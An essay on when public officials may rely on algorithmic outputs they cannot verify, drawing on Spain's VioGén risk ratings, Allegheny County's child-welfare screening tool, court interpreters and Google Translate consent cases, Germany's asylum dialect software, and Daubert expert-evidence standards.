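# Algorithms as Tools of Government, and When Officials May Trust Outputs They Cannot Verify

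## What calling an algorithm a tool claims, and what an official may be unable to check

Public authorities use algorithms to help make decisions about particular people, such as whether a woman needs police protection, whether a caseworker should visit a family, or whether a defendant may go home before trial. The algorithm produces an output, which can be a score, a match, a translation, a measurement or a text. An official, meaning anyone who exercises public power over others, then acts on the output, often with no way to tell whether it is right. Authorities commonly respond to this worry by saying that the algorithm is only a tool, and that a human makes the decision and is accountable for it. How far this mere-tool claim holds up depends on exactly what it means.

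One night in 2022, Lobna Hemid went to a Madrid police station after her husband had beaten her. Before she left, an officer clicked through 35 yes-or-no questions (had he used a weapon, were there economic problems, had he shown controlling behaviour) in VioGén, the software Spanish police use to estimate the risk of another attack. VioGén returned "Low Risk". The police accepted the rating, and her husband later killed her (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). The officer could see the answers and the rating but had no independent way to tell whether the rating was right.

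### Three claims in one

Calling VioGén a tool implies three claims: that the algorithm provides information without making a judgement, that the user decides, and that the user is accountable for the result. People tend to make these claims together, but any of them can be false while the others are true. For example, a minister is accountable for decisions that her staff made. A clerk may be free to refuse a recommendation that already contains a judgement about the applicant. An officer may make a decision without anyone holding the officer accountable when it turns out badly.

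In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, the call screeners who take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect have seen a risk score since August 2016 before deciding whether a report should be investigated. The county's Department of Human Services calls the software a tool, and its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says the model "supports" screeners and their supervisors. Some referrals are marked for automatic "screen-in", which means investigation. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the mark sets a default but does not require anyone to investigate. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed the default in 61 percent of the marked referrals.

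Spanish officers may also raise a VioGén score by hand. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. This figure does not by itself show that the police have handed the decision over, as critics infer, because officers who examined every case carefully and found the rating sound 95 percent of the time would produce the same figure. It also isn't directly comparable with the American figure of 61 percent, which covers only the referrals that the software had marked for investigation. The American figure shows that screeners can depart from the default and often do, but not whether they did so in the right cases.

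An official who wants to depart from a score also needs a reason to do so. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, argues that someone who does not know how much weight the algorithm gave a factor cannot know whether it gave that factor enough. Suppose a woman tells an officer that her husband has just lost his job. If the rating already takes this into account, raising the score counts the same fact twice, but if it does not, leaving the score alone ignores the fact. The officer has the power to decide but lacks the information to use it well. So the claim that the user decides can correctly describe who has authority but give almost no information about who settled the matter.

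The claim that the user answers for the result is also hard to apply. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports on another Spanish woman, whose rating meant that she was never a police priority. Espejo, a chief inspector who had not commanded the case, conceded to the BBC that VioGén sometimes fails and that something had gone wrong with this assessment, but she added, "The only guilty party is the person who killed Lina." That is correct about the crime but does not address who answers for the assessment. The officers can blame the software, and the people who run it can reply that the officers were free to raise the score.

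Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described this pattern long before the current systems existed. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* summarizes her warning that accountability erodes because many hands build and run a system, people come to accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and developers refuse to answer for their products. Of these four causes, only blaming the computer conflicts with the claim that an algorithm is merely a tool. The other three can persist under that claim, because an institution that names the user as responsible has a reason not to investigate further.

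### What Johnson and Bryson defend

The best philosophical argument for the tool view concerns what responsibility requires. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, uses a standard account of action with five conditions. An agent must have internal mental states, including an intention to act. An outward event, such as a bodily movement, must occur. The internal state must cause that event, the event must have an effect in the world, and the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm. Johnson grants that computers satisfy every condition except the one about mental states. A change inside the machine causes a change on a screen, which can hurt somebody. But a computer forms no intention to act, and in her view such intentions come from freedom, which makes praise and blame make sense.

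She considers the reply that some systems, such as neural networks, do not behave deterministically and so might be free in some sense. She answers that we cannot know whether this resembles human freedom in the respect that matters to morality. That is weaker than her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents by themselves. The weaker claim is enough for an official, because nobody can summon VioGén to explain itself over the death of Lobna Hemid, and punishing it would make no sense.

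Bryson (2010), in *Robots should be slaves*, reaches a similar conclusion on policy grounds. She argues that robots should bear no legal or moral responsibility because people own them entirely and determine their goals, directly or through the way the machines learn. Treating robots as persons, she argues, leads people and institutions to misallocate resources and responsibility. In *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, a post on a Princeton University blog, she describes the political danger. Shifting responsibility to a robot, she says, abandons or obscures the obligations of the people and institutions that made it, and talk of killer robots ends up protecting those makers.

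Neither philosopher, however, fully supports the claim that an algorithm is a mere tool. Johnson holds that computer systems are "far from neutral". A designer builds a system to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and it keeps that disposition after the designer's work is done. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it went off. She wants moral evaluation to cover designer, artefact and user together. Bryson also holds people responsible, chiefly those who make and own the machine. Both arguments show that the algorithm is not responsible for the result. Concluding that the user alone is responsible would take a further argument, which neither philosopher makes.

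Johnson also argues that not understanding a program does not excuse the people who design or use it. She imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns as it goes, until neither its designer nor its user knows precisely how it works. In her view, both are engaged in risky behaviour and ought to be careful about what they set going. By the same reasoning, relying on an output that an official cannot check is itself a choice, and both the official and the institution that supplied the software may have to account for it.

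### What the designers settled beforehand

If designers matter as much as Johnson thinks, the claim that an algorithm merely reports looks doubtful. Consider what a screener in Allegheny County learns from a score. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), an account of the tool's methodology, the county's Department of Human Services describes a scheme with two models for each child. One predicted placement, meaning removal from the home. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The department gives the example of a referral that names two children:

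| | Placement model | Re-referral model |
|---|---|---|
| Older child | 12 | 15 |
| Younger child | 7 | 11 |

The screener would see the number 15, the highest of the four. In this example, it came from the model of repeat reports, which the department found less strongly linked to serious abuse and neglect, the outcome it cared about most. A screener who took the 15 as a measure of danger would have misread it and had little way of knowing.

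By 2024 the county was describing a different target. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. This is closer to what a screener wants to know, but it still predicts what a court will do, and courts act on what investigators bring them. Someone had to choose removal as the proxy for harm, two years as the period, and a way to combine several numbers into one. People can reasonably disagree about each of these decisions, which were all made before the screener took a call.

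The word "Low" in VioGén's rating hides a similar decision. An estimate of probability might count as a report, but calling that probability low is a judgment about how much danger justifies how much protection. In the simplest case, suppose that protecting a woman costs C, that an attack which protection would have prevented does harm H, and that p is the probability of such an attack. Protection is then worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/H. This threshold depends on how bad one thinks an attack is compared with the cost of guarding a house, and no amount of data on past attacks can supply that comparison. The threshold matters because each level of risk brings its own package of measures. AlgorithmWatch lists occasional discreet checks at the bottom of the scale, and an alarm button, tracking of the aggressor or a guard on the house at the top.

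A defender of the tool view can reply that, throughout the law, legislatures and agencies settle contested questions in advance so that officials need not reopen them case by case. Bell draws this analogy between rules and algorithms. In 1960 the United States Federal Aviation Administration barred everyone over sixty from piloting commercial flights because the risk of heart attack rises with age. The rule grounded many pilots whose hearts were healthier than those of younger colleagues. An algorithm that weighed many health factors would have wrongly grounded fewer of them. The reply shows that settling questions in advance is not objectionable in itself. But Bell adds that American courts expect some intelligible connection between the trait a rule picks out and the harm it is meant to prevent, and that agencies commonly publish a proposed rule and take comments before it binds anyone.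 The choice of what an algorithm predicts may go through no such procedure. Allegheny County did consult its residents and commission an ethical review and an independent evaluation, which puts it in a better position than an authority that simply buys a product.

Designers can also state their choices openly even when nobody can follow the computation. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose explaining an algorithm by the goal its designers gave it and a measure of how far it achieves that goal. An official who had both would at least know what the algorithm's output was meant to represent.

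### Secrecy, complexity and lack of training

Opacity usually means that a user cannot see how an algorithm produced its output. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) attributes it to intentional concealment, technical illiteracy, and the size or complexity of the model. The remedy depends on the cause. A legislature or court can order an agency to disclose a secret formula. Training, or a colleague with the right education, can help an official who does not understand statistics. But neither disclosure nor training will make a very large model intelligible.

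VioGén's algorithm is secret but not very complex. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist who has run the system since its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch that it was a "simple algorithm" that gives more weight to the questions research has linked most closely to repeated violence. He declined to disclose the exact formula. Officers using the system therefore could not see how it produced a rating, because someone had decided to keep the formula secret and not because it was too complex for people to understand.

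Complexity is a different obstacle. The article on medical AI separates two forms of it, using definitions from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that even experts cannot say how the data led to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Small changes in the data, including their order, can change the result. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why the finished model gives a particular output for a particular input. Bell adds that the correlations may defy intuition. For example, a model might predict a person's taste in shoes from the fruit she buys for breakfast, and no one could explain why the two go together.

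Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think the debate overemphasizes complexity. Even the most inscrutable model has training data, design parameters and error rates that its owners can disclose. Owners who withhold these usually cite trade secrecy or say that people would "game" the system by using what they know of it to get results they do not deserve. Cofone and Strandburg would not take these claims at face value, because they treat developers and the authorities that use their products as agents of the public who may have their own interests to protect. They also point out that disclosure can be selective, because the people subject to a decision, the general public and commercial competitors want different information and would use it differently. According to an Associated Press report carried by the Pulitzer Center, families and their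 lawyers in Allegheny County may not know the score that the screener sees.

Officials can understand a tool and still doubt its outputs. In the department's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), screening staff reported a good understanding of the tool, yet 72 percent thought scores occasionally seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent thought they did a moderate amount of the time. The scores may have been wrong, or experienced staff may have misjudged what the data could detect. A screener who disagrees with a score on the day of the call has no correct answer to compare it with.

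### When an output cannot be checked

That last difficulty differs from opacity. *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (Sarid and Ben-Zvi, 2023), which is mainly about the duty to give reasons, calls an algorithm inscrutable when one cannot independently verify its predictions on receiving them. A face recognition program may be a black box, but an official can compare the two photographs and see whether they show the same person. When a program predicts that a defendant will commit an offence if released on bail, the official has no such way to check the prediction.

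An official may also be unable to verify the output of a transparent algorithm. If the Spanish authorities published VioGén's formula, any officer could add up the points and confirm that the answers yield "Low Risk", but she would still not know whether the woman in front of her was safe. Sarid and Ben-Zvi limit their criticism to algorithms that people cannot interpret or explain, which makes sense if the worry is that citizens live under decisions they cannot understand. An explanation is less useful to an official who wants to know whether an output is true, because it can expose a mistake, such as a question that the officer answered wrongly, but cannot confirm a forecast.

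The face match deserves more suspicion than the contrast suggests. The software searches a large collection of photographs for those that most resemble the image from the crime scene, so a wrong candidate will usually look much like the right one. An officer who compares the two pictures by eye is checking for the same resemblance that the software used to choose the candidate. If the picture is blurred, or she assumes that the software is better at matching faces than she is, her check may add very little. A fingerprint, or proof that the candidate was in another city that day, would be better evidence because it does not depend on how he looks. Still, there is a fact about who was in the picture, and the police can investigate it.

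It also matters whether anyone else can check the output. A judge who knows no Arabic cannot tell whether a translation from Arabic is accurate, but a bilingual lawyer in the same courtroom can. López Ossorio could recompute a VioGén rating that the officer had to take as given. In both examples, the institution could bring in someone able to check the output for the official. Sarid and Ben-Zvi's bail forecast is a harder case because nobody, including the people who wrote the program, can check it on the day of the hearing.

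Even later events do not settle whether a single forecast was right. If the software rates a thousand women as low risk, and each has a true risk of 2 percent, about twenty will be attacked even though no rating was mistaken. The death of Lobna Hemid is therefore a strong reason to investigate her rating, but it does not by itself prove that the rating was wrong. Similarly, when the police guard a woman rated at high risk and no attack follows, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. People can check a large number of forecasts against what happened, allowing for the measures that the police took. An official can learn from such a test how often ratings of this kind are wrong, but not whether a particular rating is wrong.

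### Relying on a thing and trusting a person

An official who cannot check an output has to depend on a thing or a person, and it matters which. Relying on a thing means acting on the expectation that it will work, and a good record is reason enough to do that. Trusting a person involves more, because she knows that others depend on her and can take care for that reason. If she is careless or lies, she wrongs them, which a faulty machine does not do. If Johnson is right about mental states, software cannot take care or betray trust in this sense.

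People say they trust an algorithm. In the Spanish case, this would mean both relying on the software and trusting López Ossorio and his colleagues, who chose the weights and kept the formula secret. The software's record is relevant to both. Whether to trust the team also depends on its candour and interests, so Cofone and Strandburg's warning about agents who use secrecy for their own ends applies here. Officers would have to take less on trust if the authority published the software's error rates and let outsiders confirm them.

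Officials relied on sources they could not check long before they had computers, and three of these sources can be compared with algorithms. An interpreter translates a witness's words for a judge who does not know the language, and the law has sometimes treated her as a conduit who adds nothing. Officials trust an instrument, such as a breathalyzer, because its reading varies reliably with what it measures. An expert witness tells the court something the judge does not know, vouches for it, and has to answer questions about it.

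## Court interpreters, machine translation and dialect recognition

When a witness testifies in a language the judge does not know, the judge depends on the interpreter to learn what the witness said. Courts have therefore adopted safeguards for interpreters, and software that does similar work can be held to the same standard.

In American federal courts, the Court Interpreters Act of 1978 requires the judge to bring in an interpreter when a party speaks only or mainly a language other than English and this hampers the party's understanding of the case. The courts' administrative office certifies interpreters by examination, and the judge should use a certified interpreter if one is reasonably available. The examination is a form of validation. The examiners know what a correct translation looks like, so passing is evidence that an interpreter usually translates correctly. Interpreters also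 swear to translate truly, which makes them answerable if they knowingly mistranslate.

Neither safeguard catches an error in a particular sentence. The court depends for that on others who know both languages, such as a lawyer, a party or a juror. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, cites a Sydney newspaper's report of a trial that a court aborted after a juror criticised the interpreter. A judge cannot tell whether such an objection is right, but she can ask the interpreter to explain the wording or call a second interpreter. The Act also lets either side ask for a sound recording. Without one, the transcript normally contains only the English, so an appeals court cannot tell from a fluent answer whether the interpreter changed anything.

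Chao (2018), in *Bifurcated Review of Interpreter Determinations Under the Court Interpreters Act*, reports that federal district courts used interpreters 189,044 times in 2003 and 282,721 times in 2008. Appeals claiming that a court had misapplied the Act numbered ten in the 1980s and at least twenty-four in a more recent period. The small number of appeals might mean that interpreters rarely make serious mistakes, or that hardly anyone can notice them.

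A new EU regulation requires the authorities to make sound recordings of asylum interviews. Germany's asylum office bought recorders and planned to have the necessary systems ready by 12 June 2026, according to *IT-Umstellung in Verbindung mit der Umsetzung der GEAS-Reform* (2026), an answer from the German federal government to members of parliament. If an applicant later claims that the interpreter garbled her story, a second interpreter can listen to what she said.

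### Whose words does the officer repeat?

The safeguards are much weaker when an interpreter works in a police interview and never comes to court. The officer then tells the jury what the suspect said, although he understood only the interpreter. The hearsay rule, which restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove what they assert, could bar this testimony. So could the Sixth Amendment, which gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against her. Neither rule bars the use of a defendant's own words against her. In December 2023, the District Court of the Virgin Islands recounted the reasoning that a defendant "cannot claim that she was denied the opportunity to confront herself."

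So a great deal depends on whether the English words count as hers. In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), the federal appeals court for the western states held that they do if the interpreter was merely a "language conduit", a channel that adds nothing of its own. The Ninth Circuit (2024), as that court is called, still applies the four factors it set out then:

- who provided the interpreter
- whether the interpreter had a reason to deceive anyone or twist what was said
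- how well qualified the interpreter was, and how good at the languages involved
- whether what people did afterwards fitted the translation.

The fourth factor checks the translation against events. If the interpreter reports that a man will deliver cocaine at noon, and he arrives at noon with cocaine, the translation was probably right on that point. The other three factors concern whether to trust the interpreter, and someone very unlike a certified court interpreter can satisfy them. In *Nazemian*, an informant's friend interpreted for a federal drug agent and did not testify. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Garcia* (1994), the interpreter was one of the conspirators, and the court still let an agent repeat the interpreter's English translation at trial.

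In *United States v. Charles* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit rejected this approach when applying the right to confront witnesses. Manoucheka Charles had arrived in Miami from Haiti with a travel document whose name and date of birth did not match the government's database. An officer who spoke no Creole questioned her through a telephone interpreter. He told the jury that, according to the interpreter, Charles had read the document on the plane and noticed that it "was illegal because it didn't fit her profile". Nothing else showed that she had known about the fraud. The government did not call the interpreter, so the defence could not ask the interpreter which Creole words Charles had used, or whether they could have meant something milder than "illegal".

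The court held that there were two speakers and two sets of statements. Charles had spoken in Creole, the interpreter had spoken in English, and the officer could repeat only the English. Interpreters convey concepts, the court reasoned, and much of what a listener needs to understand a speaker is not in the speaker's words. Charles therefore had a right to cross-examine the interpreter. Her skill made no difference, because the Supreme Court had held in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) that evidence of this kind must be tested by cross-examination, however reliable it seems. The court also knew very little about her skill, since the two sides had agreed only that she was fluent in both languages and had interpreted the interview.

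Charles lost anyway. Her lawyer had not objected at trial, so she had to show that the error was "plain", and no earlier ruling had settled the question. A concurring judge would have left the question open for the same reason. Not many other courts followed *Charles*. Tamura (2023), in *Police Interpreters in the United States*, found that most American courts still treat the interpreter as a conduit or as the defendant's agent, and the Supreme Court has not resolved the conflict. The Fifth Circuit follows the conduit rule except "in unusual circumstances".

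*Charles* gives the better account of what an interpreter does. If an interpreter added nothing, a court would have no reason to ask about her motives or skill. Ross, in a law review comment, gives the example of a Mexican defendant who, according to the interpreter, admitted knowing that his car was "loaded". He might have meant loaded with drugs or with petrol, and the interpreter had to choose the word. The conduit rule is easier to defend as a practical compromise, since police forces could hardly send every telephone interpreter to every trial.

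A recording makes the compromise less necessary. In a later case, the Eleventh Circuit allowed translated transcripts of recorded telephone calls without testimony from the original translator. An agent who had listened to the calls and one of the men on the line both testified that the English was substantially accurate, and the defence could cross-examine them. In *United States v. Lucas-Hernandez* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld the use of a border patrol agent's own translation from Spanish. If such an agent testifies, the defence can question the translator. But he is also the investigator, and without a recording his memory is the only source for the original Spanish words.

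### Asking for consent through Google Translate

At about three in the morning on 21 September 2017, Kansas state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. Wolting gave him a warning and said "Adios", then asked more questions. By Wolting's account, he finally asked whether he could search the car. Cruz-Zamora's answer included the words "yeah" and "go". Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

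The US District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018) whether a driver had consented to a search of his car. Without consent the search was unlawful, and the government had to prove that he had given it freely and with understanding. Wolting, the officer, remembered typing either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Google Translate turned the first into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" and translated that back into English as "Can I find the car". The Spanish verb *buscar* means to look for something, so the question might well confuse a man standing beside his car.

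Two professional interpreters testified. Johana Garcia, who had prepared the transcript from the patrol car's recording, said she sometimes used Google Translate as an aid but never for a whole conversation. Sara Gardner, who reviewed the audio and video, counted nine times when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. She thought he had often guessed at what the trooper meant. When the trooper apparently asked about a driving licence, Cruz-Zamora replied, "Do you have a driver for the license?", as if repeating what was on the screen. Both interpreters considered the software unreliable for conversation, and Gardner said it could not take context into account.

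The recording captured the sound of typing and then the driver's answer, but nobody had saved the English that Wolting typed or the Spanish that the screen displayed. Just before his "yes", Cruz-Zamora had told the trooper that he did not understand. Judge Carlos Murguia found that the government had not proved clear and informed consent.

The government also argued that the evidence should be admitted even if the search was unlawful. American courts sometimes allow this if the officer acted in good faith, ordinarily because he reasonably relied on someone else's mistake. The government argued that the mistake here was Google's. It added that an officer who did not speak Spanish could never tell if a translation was accurate, whether it came from software or a live interpreter. The defence replied that Wolting could not rely on his own mistake.

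In this exchange, the claim that software is a mere tool works against the official, who would normally be the one to make it. If Google Translate was only Wolting's tool, its mistranslation was part of his own conduct, like a misspelling in a letter he had typed. To benefit from the exception, the government had to describe the software as closer to a third party. Murguia did not need to choose between these descriptions, because he found Wolting's reliance on the software unreasonable. He wrote that an officer might reasonably use the service to learn a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when the officer had better options. Wolting had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable, but testified that he had not known one was available to him.

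A federal court in Texas had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *United States v. Salas Antuna*. The officer had also gotten "Puedo buscar" from Google Translate, and the court excused the error. Murguia noted that the Texas officer had first asked in English and pointed at the trunk, and that the driver had opened it. Opening the trunk is the sort of later conduct that is relevant under *Nazemian*'s fourth factor. Wolting testified that he had pointed from his eyes to the car, but the driver he stopped only said yes and then stood where he was told.

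The government was right that Wolting could not judge the Spanish, but he could have translated it back into English, as Gardner did for the court, and seen "find" where he had written "search". This check takes seconds and needs no Spanish. It can miss a bad translation or make a good one look bad, but here it would have given him a reason to rephrase. He could also have shown the driver a consent form that a competent translator had written beforehand. In an earlier Kansas case that Murguia discussed, the officer had done much the same with a request in Spanish.

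The interpreters were judging the quality of 2017 software. Current language models can consider a whole conversation when they translate a sentence, so Gardner's objection about context no longer applies in the same form. A court facing a similar search today would need tests of the product the officer used, covering the languages, dialects and kind of conversation in question. Better translation would not have made up for the missing record, since it would not have shown what Wolting typed or what the driver was answering.

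### Volokh's blind test

Volokh, an American law professor, published *Chief Justice Robots* the year after the Kansas ruling. He thought that translation software was not yet good enough for courts but soon would be. He argues that a court should decide when to switch by judging what the software produces, not how it works, as one would with a human being. He proposes a contest called the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. In his example, the program and ten average human translators each translate ten passages, and ten people fluent in both languages mark the results without knowing which came from the machine. If the software does at least as well as the average human, the court should accept it.

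Volokh chooses the average interpreter as the standard because that is who a court would otherwise get. Good interpreters are scarce and expensive, and he cites a study of medical consultations in which even professionals had an error rate of 25 percent. Software might serve speakers of some accents badly, or prefer the more incriminating meaning of an ambiguous word. Volokh replies that people have biases too, and that the panel should judge both software and interpreters for bias. He also notes that turning "I didn't do it" into "I did it" is worse than a clumsy phrase, so a court should consider the seriousness of mistakes as well as their number.

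Volokh is right that opacity alone is no reason to refuse a machine. Nobody can see how a human interpreter arrives at a sentence either, and courts don't ask to. But the test measures only how often a translator errs, and a court also needs to know how many errors go uncorrected. Suppose that in the same amount of testimony a human makes ten serious mistakes, of which people in the room catch six, while software makes eight, of which they catch two. The software does better on the test but leaves six false statements on the record, compared with the human's four. These figures are invented, and the comparison could go the other way, for example if the software displayed both languages on a screen for everyone to read. A fair test would include the people, screens and recordings around the machine. Volokh partly addresses this by requiring that the software be able to ask clarifying questions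 and accept corrections, as a good interpreter constantly does.

A translation program also repeats its mistakes for everyone who types the same words, until the company corrects it. The officers in Texas and Kansas, in separate cases, received the same unsuitable verb. Two human interpreters might both have erred, but probably not in the same way, so a lawyer who caught one's mistake would have learned little about the other's work. With software, finding a mistake once can lead to a correction for every user, but only if somebody collects the complaints and the company acts on them.

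A human interpreter swears an oath, and a court can question her about a word or dismiss her for a mistake. If Johnson is right that a computer has no intentions, software cannot swear an oath or answer questions in the sense that matters. Saving both the original sound and the machine's output would provide some of the same protection. With those records, a linguist could have told Charles's jury what the Creole meant, and would have had better evidence than a telephone interpreter's memory of one call among many. But *Charles* gave the defendant a right to confront the human speaker of the English words. If a program produces those words, the defendant might have nobody to confront, even though the words could do her just as much harm. A court that adopts a machine interpreter because it passes Volokh's test should therefore decide beforehand who keeps the record, who investigates complaints,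 and who pays for a human expert when the defendant disputes the translation.

### The German asylum office's dialect software

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used software called DIAS, short for dialect identification assistance system, since 2017 to estimate where asylum seekers come from. An applicant who has no valid passport, or whose papers look doubtful, describes a picture over the telephone in their mother tongue for about two minutes. The software compares the recording with statistical models of different dialects and produces a report for the applicant's file. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) gives the example of a result of 85 percent Gulf Arabic, 10 percent Levantine and 5 percent Maghrebi.

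A DIAS report gives the caseworker a judgement about the speaker based on sounds the speaker did not choose, whereas an interpreter at least conveys a message that the speaker can correct. For the report to establish the speaker's country, the software must recognise the dialect, and the dialect must then reveal the country. Even a correct result of "Levantine" would not distinguish a Syrian from a Lebanese. Verfassungsblog also points to people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects, and those whose speech has changed during years in other countries.

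In 2022, members of parliament asked the German federal government for the error rate of its dialect recognition software. The government replied in *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* that there was no error rate in that sense, because the result was only a hint about origin and had no evidential status. It gave a "recognition rate", measured in tests, of about 85 percent for the Arabic dialects, up from about 80 percent before the migration office first retrained its models in 2021. The rate was 73 percent for Dari and Persian, which the office had just added. A year later, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* gave an Arabic rate of about 87 percent, and the government again said there was no error rate.

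Calling the software a mere tool does not show that its output is reliable. A hint can be wrong, and if the software recognises 85 percent of test recordings, it fails on the other 15 percent. A caseworker needs to know how often the report is mistaken to decide how much weight to give it.

The figures from actual cases are harder to interpret. The 2022 answer lists how often the report supported the origin that first-time applicants without passports had claimed:

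| Claimed origin | 2020 | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 90.9% | 92.3% | 95.8% |
| Syria | 73.0% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| Sudan | 64.0% | 53.8% | 29.4% |
| Yemen | too few cases | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| All applicants | 78.7% | 77.5% | 76.3% |

If every applicant told the truth and the software performed as it did in the tests, roughly 15 reports in 100 would still name the wrong dialect, so the remainder is not the share of applicants who lied. The figures don't measure accuracy either, because nobody knows the true origin of most of these people. The most striking change was among applicants who said they were Yemeni. Within months, the software's results went from nearly always supporting their claims to usually not supporting them. More of them may have made false claims, the group may have changed in some other way, or the software or the staff's reading of it may have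 changed. None of the software's five Arabic categories (Iraqi, Maghrebi, Levantine, Gulf and Egyptian) is named after Yemen or Sudan, so someone had to decide which result counted as support. The government warned in 2023 that staff enter these results by hand and that the results have limited reliability.

Caseworkers are supposed to treat the report as one indication among several, use it to prepare specific questions for the hearing, and raise any contradiction with the applicant's account there. The government told parliament that a result could neither confirm nor refute what an applicant said, but the office's *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren* tells staff that the comparison can support the "verification or falsification" of the country of origin. A companion instruction, the *Dienstanweisung für das AVS*, describes the software as optional support but also lists more valid asylum decisions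 among its aims, which the software could hardly achieve without influencing some decisions.

The report may have considerable influence, because an applicant without papers often has little evidence besides a story and a way of speaking. According to Verfassungsblog, the office could not specify how caseworkers weigh the report in their final decisions. It does not properly train them in how the software works or where it fails, and gives them no specific training on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. A caseworker who asks harder questions because of a false report may also notice hesitations she would otherwise have missed, and take them as confirmation of the report.

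The office may commission a language report from a human linguist, but only in exceptional cases, when considerable doubt remains after the hearing. The applicant then gives a new speech sample at a separate appointment. The government keeps no count of these reports. A linguist can identify the sounds and expressions behind her conclusion, ask whether the applicant grew up somewhere else, and say when a sample is inconclusive. The software's percentages look more precise, but a recognition rate of 85 percent across many recordings does not establish that 85 percent results for individual speakers are right 85 times in 100.

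Linguists have doubted that automated analysis of this kind gives reliable results. Volokh's contest would be a good way to measure its reliability, with the software and several linguists classifying the same recordings of people whose origins are securely known, including some who have lived abroad for years. The government's 2022 answer gave no error rate for human language reports, so its figure for the software cannot be compared with one for human analysts. In a pilot project, the office sent anonymised samples to the Netherlands for linguistic examination. A technical university in Nuremberg carried out an external evaluation of the software in 2024, but the office had not published the results by June 2026.

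Meanwhile the office's use of DIAS grew from 9,923 runs in 2020 to 15,052 in 2021 and 29,632 in 2022, with another 22,947 in the first half of 2023. The software cost about 3.8 million euros from 2017 to 2021. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, judged the office's digital tools, including dialect recognition, expensive, prone to error and seldom helpful. The office stopped using the software for Pashto in April 2023 but in June 2026 still used it for the five Arabic dialects, Dari and Persian. Applicants may dispute a report at their hearing, but they cannot find out how the software classified their speech or how much the result counted. Verfassungsblog found no pending court cases about it.

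## The judge and the expert witness

When an expert witness tells a judge whether a drug causes birth defects, the other side often has an expert who disagrees. *Trials & tribulations*, an essay on science in American courts, cites an estimate that by 1990 about 70 percent of cases in the United States involved expert testimony. Courts therefore have long experience choosing between sources whose work the judge cannot check.

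### Bendectin and the four factors

Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller had serious birth defects. Their mothers had taken Bendectin, a prescription drug for nausea, during pregnancy, and the families sued its maker, Merrell Dow. The company relied on an epidemiologist who had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients. None of the studies had found that the drug caused malformations in human fetuses. The families answered with eight experts, who cited experiments on animals and in test tubes, chemical similarities between Bendectin and substances known to cause birth defects, and their own reanalysis of data from the published studies. The reanalysis had not been published or peer-reviewed.

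The lower courts ruled for the company. The appeals court applied a test from 1923, which admitted a scientific method only if it had gained general acceptance in its field. In the Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the justices held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced that test. Trial judges now had to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was scientifically valid and whether it fitted the facts of the case. The Court suggested that they consider:

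- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate, and any standards that control how people use it
- whether it has gained general acceptance among the relevant scientists.

Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed that the 1923 test no longer applied but dissented from this advice. He accepted that judges had some duty to screen expert testimony, but did not think it required or allowed them to become "amateur scientists". He said he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability", and suspected that some other judges would not know either.

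The Ninth Circuit, which had to reconsider the case, shared his discomfort. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes the court's description of its judges as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". The court ruled against the families again in 1995. Much of its reasoning concerned whether the experts had done their research before anyone hired them for a lawsuit, and whether other scientists had reviewed it. A judge can answer these questions about the source of an opinion without knowing how a fetus develops.

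The court also required evidence that Bendectin more than doubled the risk, because the families had to show that the drug had more likely than not caused these particular injuries. Suppose that 10 babies in 10,000 have a certain defect without the drug and 15 in 10,000 have it with the drug. The drug is then harmful, but it accounts for only 5 of the 15 cases, so any one child's defect probably has another cause. A judge can follow this arithmetic, but she depends on the experts for the two rates.

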